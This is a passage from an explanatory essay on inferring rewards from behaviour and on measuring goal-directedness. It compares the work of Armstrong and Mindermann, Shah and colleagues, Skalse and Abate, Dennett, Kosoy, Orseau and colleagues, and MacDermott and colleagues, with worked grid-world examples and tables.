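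Whether people are like this robot is an empirical question. If the shortest program for someone's behaviour has one part that represents what the person wants and another that works out how to get it, the sensible pair could be the shortest of all. If the program has no such parts, somebody has to decide how to separate what the person wants from how they pursue it, and the disagreements between cultures suggest that specifying this separation would take many bits. The long failure to find a simple method is only weak evidence for the second possibility, because nobody has found the shortest program for human behaviour either.

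The argument about degenerate pairs may also prove too much, because the same construction works in physics, where few people would conclude that simplicity is no use in finding the laws of nature. Laws and initial conditions together describe the history of the universe. The same three steps show that the law "this history happens", with no initial conditions, is nearly as short as the best description.

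Physicists, however, can set up many different starting conditions and see what happens under the same laws, whereas nobody can give a person a new reward function and watch the same planner pursue it. The closest substitute is to watch people do tasks for which the observer already knows their reward, but the observer can't get that knowledge from behaviour alone.

On balance, the objection succeeds against the conjecture but not against the theorem. Simplicity may favour the sensible pair, but nobody has shown that it does. The sensible pair can be simpler than the reversed pair by at most a constant that depends on the language, and more observation will not widen the difference.

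### Learning the planner from examples

Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn the planner under some extra assumptions. They assumed that the demonstrator plans the same way in similar environments. This isn't enough by itself, because the planner in the reversed pair also plans the same way everywhere. They therefore also assumed either that the observer knows the demonstrator's reward in some of the tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

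The experiments used 8,000 demonstrations per run on random 14 by 14 grids with walls and seven squares with rewards or penalties. There were twelve simulated demonstrators. One was optimal, one short-sighted, one overconfident and one underconfident, and two were prone to temptation by nearby rewards in different ways. The other six were noisy copies of these.

Shah and colleagues used the known rewards by training the planner on 7,000 tasks and then inferring the rewards in the other 1,000. They used the assumption of near-optimality by first training the planner to imitate an optimal agent and then adjusting the planner and rewards together. They also tried this joint training without the first step. The table compares these methods with networks trained to imitate a fixed type of demonstrator. The reward column shows the share of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner earned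 using the inferred reward. The last column shows how often the learned planner and reward predicted the demonstrator's actions after the walls had moved. Both columns are averages over the twelve demonstrators.

| Assumption about the planner | Reward earned | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 67.0% | 59% |
| Noisily optimal | 79.7% | 59% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 60% |
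| Learned jointly, near-optimal start | 86.4% | 61% |
| Learned jointly, no special start | 2.6% | 69% |

Joint training without the special start predicted all twelve demonstrators best, but the rewards it inferred were almost worthless, earning the same 2.6% for every demonstrator. This suggests that the inferred reward had little to do with the demonstrations and that the planner alone accounted for the predictions, as in the indifferent pair. An observer who chose between these methods by how well they predicted behavior, even in new environments, would pick the one with the worst reward.

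The two methods with an extra assumption did better on average than assuming a fixed planner, but Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed because a neural network only approximates a planner. For the optimal demonstrator, the reward inferred with an exact planner earned 98.1%, compared with 87–89% for the learned planners. They say this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. That is fair for demonstrators without noise, but in their full results, rewards inferred with the exact planner earned under 9% for two of the noisy demonstrators, and only 71.9% on average. All the demonstrators were simulated, and most were close to optimal, so assuming near-optimality was mostly correct.

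### The cost of assuming the wrong planner

Researchers in both fields that Rawat and Rust survey still assume a planner. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how wrong this assumption can be before it leads to the wrong reward. They consider a learner that has unlimited data but assumes a different planner from the one the person uses, and ask whether the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true one. A stricter test is whether the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

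The assumption of exact optimality tolerates no error. The noisy planner that Ramachandran and Amir used, which favours actions with higher optimal value, tolerates much more. With it, the learner finds the right optimal policies as long as the person takes every action at least sometimes and takes the best ones most often. Suppose someone takes the best of four actions 40% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. The learner will be wrong about how much better the best action is, but right about which action is best.

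This noisy planner passes the stricter test only if nothing but its rationality parameter is wrong. The same is true of maximum causal entropy and its corresponding parameter, the weight on entropy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds that the ranking stays correct even if this weight depends on the person's reward.

None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. For example, suppose an animal can eat one berry now or three berries two steps later, and its discount factor is 0.5. The three berries are worth only 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 now, so it eats the single berry. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will mistake this impatience for a lack of interest in the larger meal, and conclude that the later meal is worth at most 1/0.81, or about 1.23 berries. If a keeper with a discount factor of 0.9 then plans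 on the animal's behalf, the inferred reward favours the single berry, even though the true reward favours waiting by 2.43 to 1.

These results require the optimal policies or the ranking of policies to match exactly, so even a tiny error counts as a failure. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, instead measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the rewards rank all policies identically. They conclude that very mild errors in the assumed planner can still cause very large errors in the inferred reward. The previous section's corridor reward, with entries of around 1,000, is an example where the error is in the assumed dynamics.

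A preference for simple reward functions can protect against some mistakes about the planner, as long as the learner already knows roughly what the planner is. Skalse and Abate note that a wrong discount factor may do no harm if the true reward function rewards only one particular transition and the learner considers only reward functions of that kind. The discount factor then doesn't affect which policies are optimal, because there is no other reward to weigh that one against.

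Another partial remedy is to estimate some features of the planner. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) fits the rationality parameter instead of setting it to 1. This improved the inferred rewards in simulations where short-sighted people compared options. The paper also notes that a bias may affect some kinds of feedback more than others. Someone with false beliefs about the dynamics will give poor demonstrations, because demonstrations require planning. A learner that knows about the bias might therefore do better to ask for another kind of feedback. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, suggest analysing more realistic models that include hyperbolic discounting, in which people's preferences can reverse as a reward gets closer.

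### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann's remedy is to add "normative assumptions", their term for assumptions about the planner or the reward that observations alone can't justify. People routinely judge what others want and when they are irrational, and their judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to people as well as machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity.

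Several methods in earlier sections already rely on assumptions of this kind. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues ruled out the reversed task by assuming that a demonstrator does at least as well as random actions would. The near-optimal start in Shah and colleagues' experiment has the same effect.

The choice between pairs also affects what counts as manipulation. Suppose an advertisement makes people buy a product they would otherwise have ignored. In one pair, people are still rational and their reward now includes the product. In another, their reward is unchanged, but the advertisement has interfered with their planner. Both pairs fit the purchases, but the advertisement overrides what people want only in the second.

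An observer might also look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which fits two rewards that are exact opposites in this situation. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that his hand is stronger.

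If Alice is a computer program, an observer could settle the question by reading her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. But this only works if the variable called "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning. If Alice is human, the observer would have to work out what the corresponding brain activity represents. Watching her play other hands would also help in practice, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people who draw conclusions from such observations already rely on many normative assumptions.

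Excluding the three degenerate pairs and the reversed pair takes only a few bits, but many other pairs remain, such as one in which the person is rational at work and indifferent at home. Each further exclusion makes the assumptions longer, and Armstrong and Mindermann leave open how few assumptions would be enough.

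## What the degenerate rewards show about goals defined as short descriptions

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer assumes that a person has a goal and tries to find out what it is. Other researchers ask when a system has a goal, and a common answer is that it has one if describing the goal compresses its behaviour well. Anyone who defines goals this way has to decide what to do about the degenerate rewards, because the zero reward describes a robot with no goal, and the policy-copying reward describes one whose only goal is to do what it already does.

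### Dennett's patterns

The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who uses "the intentional stance" to mean predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses some of his examples. The intentional stance doesn't help with a falling stone, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it's too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions.

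Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses compression to explain when a pattern is real. His example is a picture of 900 dots that shows five black bars partly hidden by random noise. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, and the picture contains a pattern if some description of it is shorter. One way to describe it is to specify the bars and then correct the dots that the noise changed. If a quarter of the dots need correcting, listing them by number takes over 2,000 bits, but an efficient code takes about 730, so describing the bars still saves up to 170 bits. If half need correcting, it saves nothing. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, calls such patterns objective because they depend on mathematical facts about compressibility.

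In a footnote, Dennett considers a trick that resembles the policy-copying reward, in which someone names the pictures A to F and then sends just the letter "F". The letter doesn't count as a short description, because the names have to belong to a system that can describe any picture of 900 dots, and in such a system a name can take the full 900 bits.

His main example is a chess computer built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. The computer would take up about 10¹³ cells. An observer who knows it plays chess can predict its next move by looking for a good one, instead of calculating the state of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps.

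In this example, the intentional stance saves computation but doesn't shorten the description, because the Game of Life is deterministic and the starting position and the rule already describe everything the computer will ever do. The stance makes prediction much faster, but less accurate if the program sometimes plays badly. A definition based only on description length would miss most of what makes the stance useful here.

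### Why a short reward is not enough

In the simplest definition of this kind, a policy has a goal if training an agent on some short reward function would produce that policy. For example, a robot trained with a reward of 1 at the exit of a maze has a goal by this definition.

One objection is that the policy "always take action A" meets the definition but doesn't seem to have a goal. It is about as short as a policy can be, and the reward that copies it, "1 for taking action A", is just as short. Requiring a short reward function therefore rules out copying only when the policy itself is long.

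One could reply that a robot with the goal of taking action A would make sure it could keep doing so, for example by protecting the button from damage, and this robot does not. One could also reply that a goal should concern the world and not just the agent's own output. Both replies add a requirement beyond shortness to the definition.

The zero reward is also a problem because every policy is optimal under it. Training on it could produce any policy, depending on how the training method breaks ties. Unless the definition specifies a rule for ties, every policy has a goal that takes almost no bits to describe.

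### Kosoy's excess complexity

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare their own measure with an earlier one by the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy, who calls it goal-directed intelligence. The idea is that a goal explains a policy well if the goal is simple but every policy that serves it equally well is complicated. Let U be a utility function, which plays the role of the total reward, and let ζ be the agent's prior, meaning its beliefs about which environment it is in. The measure is

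g(π) = max over U and ζ of [ min K(π′) − K(U) − D(ζ₀‖ζ) ],

where the minimum is over all policies π′ that do at least as well as π, given U and ζ. The last term is a charge for unusual beliefs. It measures the divergence between ζ and a reference prior ζ₀, which favours environments with short programs.

Neither of the first two degenerate rewards gives a policy a high score. If U is zero, every policy does equally well, including the simplest one. The minimum and K(U) are then both only a few bits, so the excess is about zero.

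If U is the policy-copying reward, no other policy does as well as π, so the minimum is K(π). But the copying reward can be simpler than the policy by at most a constant, so the excess is at most that constant.

The reversed reward does even worse. If a robot takes the shortest route to its charger and U penalises it for arriving, a robot that never moves scores higher on U. The minimum is again a few bits, and subtracting K(U) makes the excess negative. This works only because the measure is based on the assumption that agents try to increase U, so a system that tries to decrease U would be described as one that tries to increase −U.

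The measure does not include the planner in the reward's description length, so the planner makes up most of the measured excess. In the hundred mazes of the previous section, the shortest program for the robot's routes took 8,006 bits and the reward for the charger took 6. Before accounting for the prior, the excess is 8,000 bits, exactly the length of the route planner. With a single maze, the excess is only 120 bits, because a 126-bit policy table is enough to specify the route.

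On the empty 8 by 8 grid, the robot reaches its charger every time, but the excess is close to zero because the policy "go right until you hit the wall, then go up" is so short. "Always take action A" scores near zero for the same reason. This deals with the objection, but it also means nothing with a very short program, such as a thermostat, can score highly.

Program length doesn't measure running time, so exhaustive search also limits the score for tasks like chess, however hard they are in practice. Kosoy therefore has a second version that replaces K with a weighted sum of program length, memory and the logarithm of running time. The sum covers both preparing a policy and using it.

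This measure handles the zero reward and the copying reward, but a similar trick with the prior seems to defeat it. Suppose a robot repeats a list of 10,000 moves that its builder chose by tossing a coin. Let the prior assign 99.9% probability to an environment where any departure from the list ends all reward forever, and the remaining 0.1% to ζ₀. The penalty for this prior is at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, however long the list is. If the agent is patient enough, only policies that copy the whole list do as well as the robot's, and copying the list takes about 10,000 bits. The utility function is short because it only adds up the rewards, so the robot's random moves get an excess of nearly 10,000 bits. Adding a penalty for the length of the program that describes the environment that punishes departures would close this loophole, because that program has to contain the list.

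### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues compare two explanations of the same behaviour. A device maps what it observes directly to actions, while an agent pursues a goal with the help of a planner. If M_d is the average probability of the behaviour over all devices in some collection, and M_g is its average over all agents, then with equal prior odds

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

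They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle can be explained as a device, which chooses each move based on its last move and what is in front of it, or as an agent, which heads for one of the balloons with some rate of error. The table gives the number of bits each explanation needs for the triangle's moves, converted from the paper's natural logarithms.

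| Behaviour | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 26 | 54 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 121 | 104 |
| Turns when it faces a wall | 29 | 66 |
| Changes its target on the way | 93 | 44 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

These results match intuition well. The triangle that changes its target counts as an agent only because the model for that test allowed the goal to change occasionally. With a single fixed goal, the agent explanation would have needed 133 bits.

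But the results also depend on the list of goals. Orseau and colleagues admit that one might describe the triangle that turns at walls as wanting to avoid them. Avoiding walls wasn't one of the four goals, so under the agent explanation the triangle could only be described as seeking balloons badly.

The zero reward and the copying reward weren't on the list either, but the formula shows how they would do. If one of A possible actions is best at each step, and the system takes the best action in k of its T moves, the behaviour has probability

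(1/(A − 1))^(T − k) / [ (T + 1) · C(T, k) ],

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose which k moves were the best ones. Under the zero reward all four of the triangle's actions are best, so the probability is (1/4)^T/(T + 1). That takes 2 bits per move plus a little more, which is slightly worse than guessing at random.

The copying reward does much better. For every device there is a copying reward that is only a few instructions longer. If those rewards are among the possible goals, and shorter goals have higher weights, the agent explanation can be worse than the device explanation by at most a constant plus the logarithm of T + 1. For example, a triangle running in circles would then count as an agent whose goal is to run in circles.

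Orseau and colleagues identify a version of this problem with a prior that penalises long computations. The prior doesn't penalise the agent explanation for the computation needed to solve Bellman's equation, so if every device can also be written as an agent, everything may look like an agent. They suggest compensating by counting the length of the goal twice. In the single maze, the copying reward would then count as 252 bits against 126 for the policy table, while the charger's reward would still count as only 12. But any robot whose real reward takes more than 63 bits to describe would also be classified as a device.

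They note that if computation carries no penalty, a device can contain a planner, so the device explanation is never worse than the agent explanation by more than the planner's length. The triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon counts as an agent because the agent explanation leads by 10 bits. No ordinary route planner is that short, so the lead would disappear if the planner's length were counted as part of the agent explanation.

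Reversal is harder to rule out here than in Kosoy's measure, because the formula averages over every error rate from 0 to 100%. Suppose the goal in the two-action corridor is room 5. A robot that always goes right takes the best action every time, and one that always goes left never takes it, but the formula gives both a probability of 1/(T + 1). The second robot counts as an agent that wants to reach room 5 and is always wrong about how to get there.

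### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, drop the comparison with devices and ask how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does. For a known utility function U, maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E[ Σ ( log π_β(aₜ | sₜ) − log(1/|A|) ) ],

where π_β is the maximum-entropy policy for U with rationality parameter β. The average is over the behaviour of the actual policy π. Choosing the best β means that doubling U doesn't change the score, and the parameter can also be negative, which makes lower utility more likely.

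Their first example is a mouse that moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction has an average log-probability of −0.50, and a random guess between two directions has −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, or one bit.

If U is zero, π_β is the uniform policy for every β, so the two logarithms are equal and the score is 0, whatever the mouse does. The same is true of any utility function whose value the agent's actions can't affect.

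Reversing the utility makes no difference to the score, because β can change sign to match. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues say this fits the aim of measuring whether the result could be an accident. They mention that one could give a negative score to any policy that does worse than random.

The copying reward gets the highest possible score for every deterministic policy. It scores 28 bits for the 14-move path across the 8 by 8 grid, while the charger's reward scores 16.3. MEG measures the bits saved in the second part of a two-part code, so counting the length of the first part as well would remove the copying reward's advantage.

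MacDermott and colleagues solve this differently, by letting the observer choose which variables the utility can depend on and leaving out the system's own actions. They warn that it would not be very informative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces. But the observer can miss a real goal by not thinking to measure what the system is after.

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tests maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) on CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where an agent must get from the top left to the top right. A cliff runs along the top row, and with probability 0.3 the wind pushes the agent one square closer to it. The agent gets 10 for a goal square, −10 for a cliff square and −1 for any other. The paper enlarges the goal from one square to four and scores the optimal policy at each size, both for the true reward and for the best reward over states that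 a neural network could find.

| Goal squares | True reward | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues report that the true reward's score fell as the task got easier, because more policies do well at an easy task. This holds overall, although the score rose slightly for the last square. The best reward found kept a high score because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a reward for just those squares predicts its path better than the true reward does. An observer who picked the reward with the highest score would infer a goal narrower than the real one. In the first row, the best reward found scored lower than the true reward, which is possible because the search only gives a lower bound.

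Mistakes reduced the scores sharply. In a separate test, a policy that was optimal except for a 10% rate of random moves scored only 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the best reward found. The scores probably fell because, in the model, mistakes are rarer where they do more harm, such as next to a cliff, whereas the random moves were equally common everywhere.

Xu and Rivera's measure can be used without naming a goal. One version measures how many times likelier a policy is to come from drawing a reward function at random and finding a near-optimal policy for it than from drawing a policy at random. In the corridor with two rooms, a random reward for each room makes "always go right" optimal half the time and "always go left" optimal the other half. Each of the four policies has a 1/4 chance of being drawn at random, so these two score 2 if we consider only exactly optimal policies.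 The robot that stays in whichever room it is in scores 0, because its policy is optimal only when the rewards are equal. If rewards can also depend on the action, this robot no longer scores 0.

Researchers trained a classifier to distinguish optimal policies from others in 10,000 small random environments. The most useful clue was how often a policy stays in the same state, which optimal policies did less. That is a sensible result for random rewards, but the same clue would count against an agent whose goal is to stay where it is.

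### Results of the four tests

For each of the three wrong rewards an observer might propose, the table shows how each account treats a robot that goes to its charger. The last column shows how the planner's cost changes.

| Account | Zero reward | Policy-copying reward | Reversed reward | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett's patterns | Saves nothing | Saves nothing if the whole code counts | Saves as much if the planner minimises | Part of the code |
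| Short reward function | Fits any policy | Fits if the policy is short | Ruled out by assuming a maximiser | Free |
| Kosoy's measure | About 0 | About 0 | Below 0, by assuming a maximiser | Adds to the score |
| Orseau and colleagues | Slightly worse than guessing | Within a small margin of a device | Can score as well as the true goal | Free |
| MacDermott and colleagues | 0 | Highest possible, unless actions are left out | Same as the true goal | Free |

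Requiring good predictions is enough to rule out the zero reward, and counting the length of the reward as part of the description rules out a reward that just copies the agent's behaviour. A definition rules out the reversed reward only if it assumes that the agent is a maximiser.

### The case for an accounting error

One reading of these results is that degenerate rewards appear when information is moved into a part of the description that nobody is counting. The zero reward looks perfect if we count the reward's length but ignore how badly it predicts, and the copying reward looks perfect if we count prediction errors but ignore the reward's length. Everything looks like an agent if we leave out the planner's length, and random moves look intelligent if strange beliefs add only 10 bits to the description. Dennett's answer to the trick with names applies to all these cases.

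This reading is strongest in the hundred mazes, where the planner and the charger's reward together are much shorter than the policy tables. The indifferent pair is nearly as short, but only because its planner contains the whole sensible pair. Anyone who read the program would find a route planner and the charger's coordinates, however the parts were labelled. The degenerate description still contains the goal, so it would be odd to conclude from it that the robot has none.

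A weakness of this reading is that "everything" has no natural boundary. The triangle heading for the magenta balloon is an agent if the length of its planner's description is divided among thousands of systems that share the planner, and a device if the full length is counted for the triangle alone. Nothing about the triangle itself determines which is right. An observer can reasonably divide the length among all the systems that the planner helps to predict, but then whether one of them has a goal depends on the others.

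### The case for a further choice

The other reading is that compression finds good predictive models, but we need a further choice to decide which part of a model is the goal. The reversed reward is the best evidence for this. Measuring the description length of the whole pair doesn't rule it out, because the reversed pair is almost as short as the sensible one, and MEG gives the two rewards exactly the same score.

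MacDermott and colleagues also prove a theorem that makes it hard to tell a final goal from a step towards it. If a robot's actions can affect its charging only through which room it enters, the robot is at least as goal-directed towards entering rooms as towards charging. This is because each room can be given a utility equal to the average utility of the charging that follows from it. Every policy then has the same expected utility as before, so the new goal predicts behaviour just as well. As they put it, an agent that is goal-directed towards next week must also be goal-directed towards tomorrow.

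Changing the environment can settle some of these questions. If someone moves the charger to another room, a robot whose goal is to charge will go to the new room, while one whose goal is only to enter the old room will not. MacDermott and colleagues suggest using such interventions to separate true goals from spurious ones. But the reversed pair passes every such test that the original pair passes.

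Dennett accepts that the choice between patterns can be up to the observer. He imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who each interpret a woman called Ella in terms of her beliefs and desires. They agree on most things but sometimes make different predictions, even about whether she will kill herself. If they are right about equally often, with no pattern in which of them is right, Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about who has described her real beliefs.

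He contrasts this with the view of another philosopher, Donald Davidson, who compares two such interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Davidson sees them as two ways of recording the same facts, so the choice between them is unimportant. The reversed pair fits this comparison better than Ella does, because it makes exactly the same predictions as the original. But recording a temperature in the other scale harms nobody, whereas a helper who acts on the reversed reward will keep the robot away from its charger.

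The first reading is right about the zero reward and the copying reward, and it gives a reasonable way to decide whether a system is worth describing in terms of a goal. But it doesn't determine the sign of the reward, and the second reading is right about that. Little information is missing, since assuming that an agent does better than random would fix the sign in most cases. But that assumption can be false. Suppose someone crosses the wires of the robot in the corridor and its planner doesn't account for the change. The robot keeps choosing "right", ends up against the wall in room 1 and stays there, so it does worse than a robot that moves at random. An observer who relied on the assumption would conclude that it was trying to avoid the charger.
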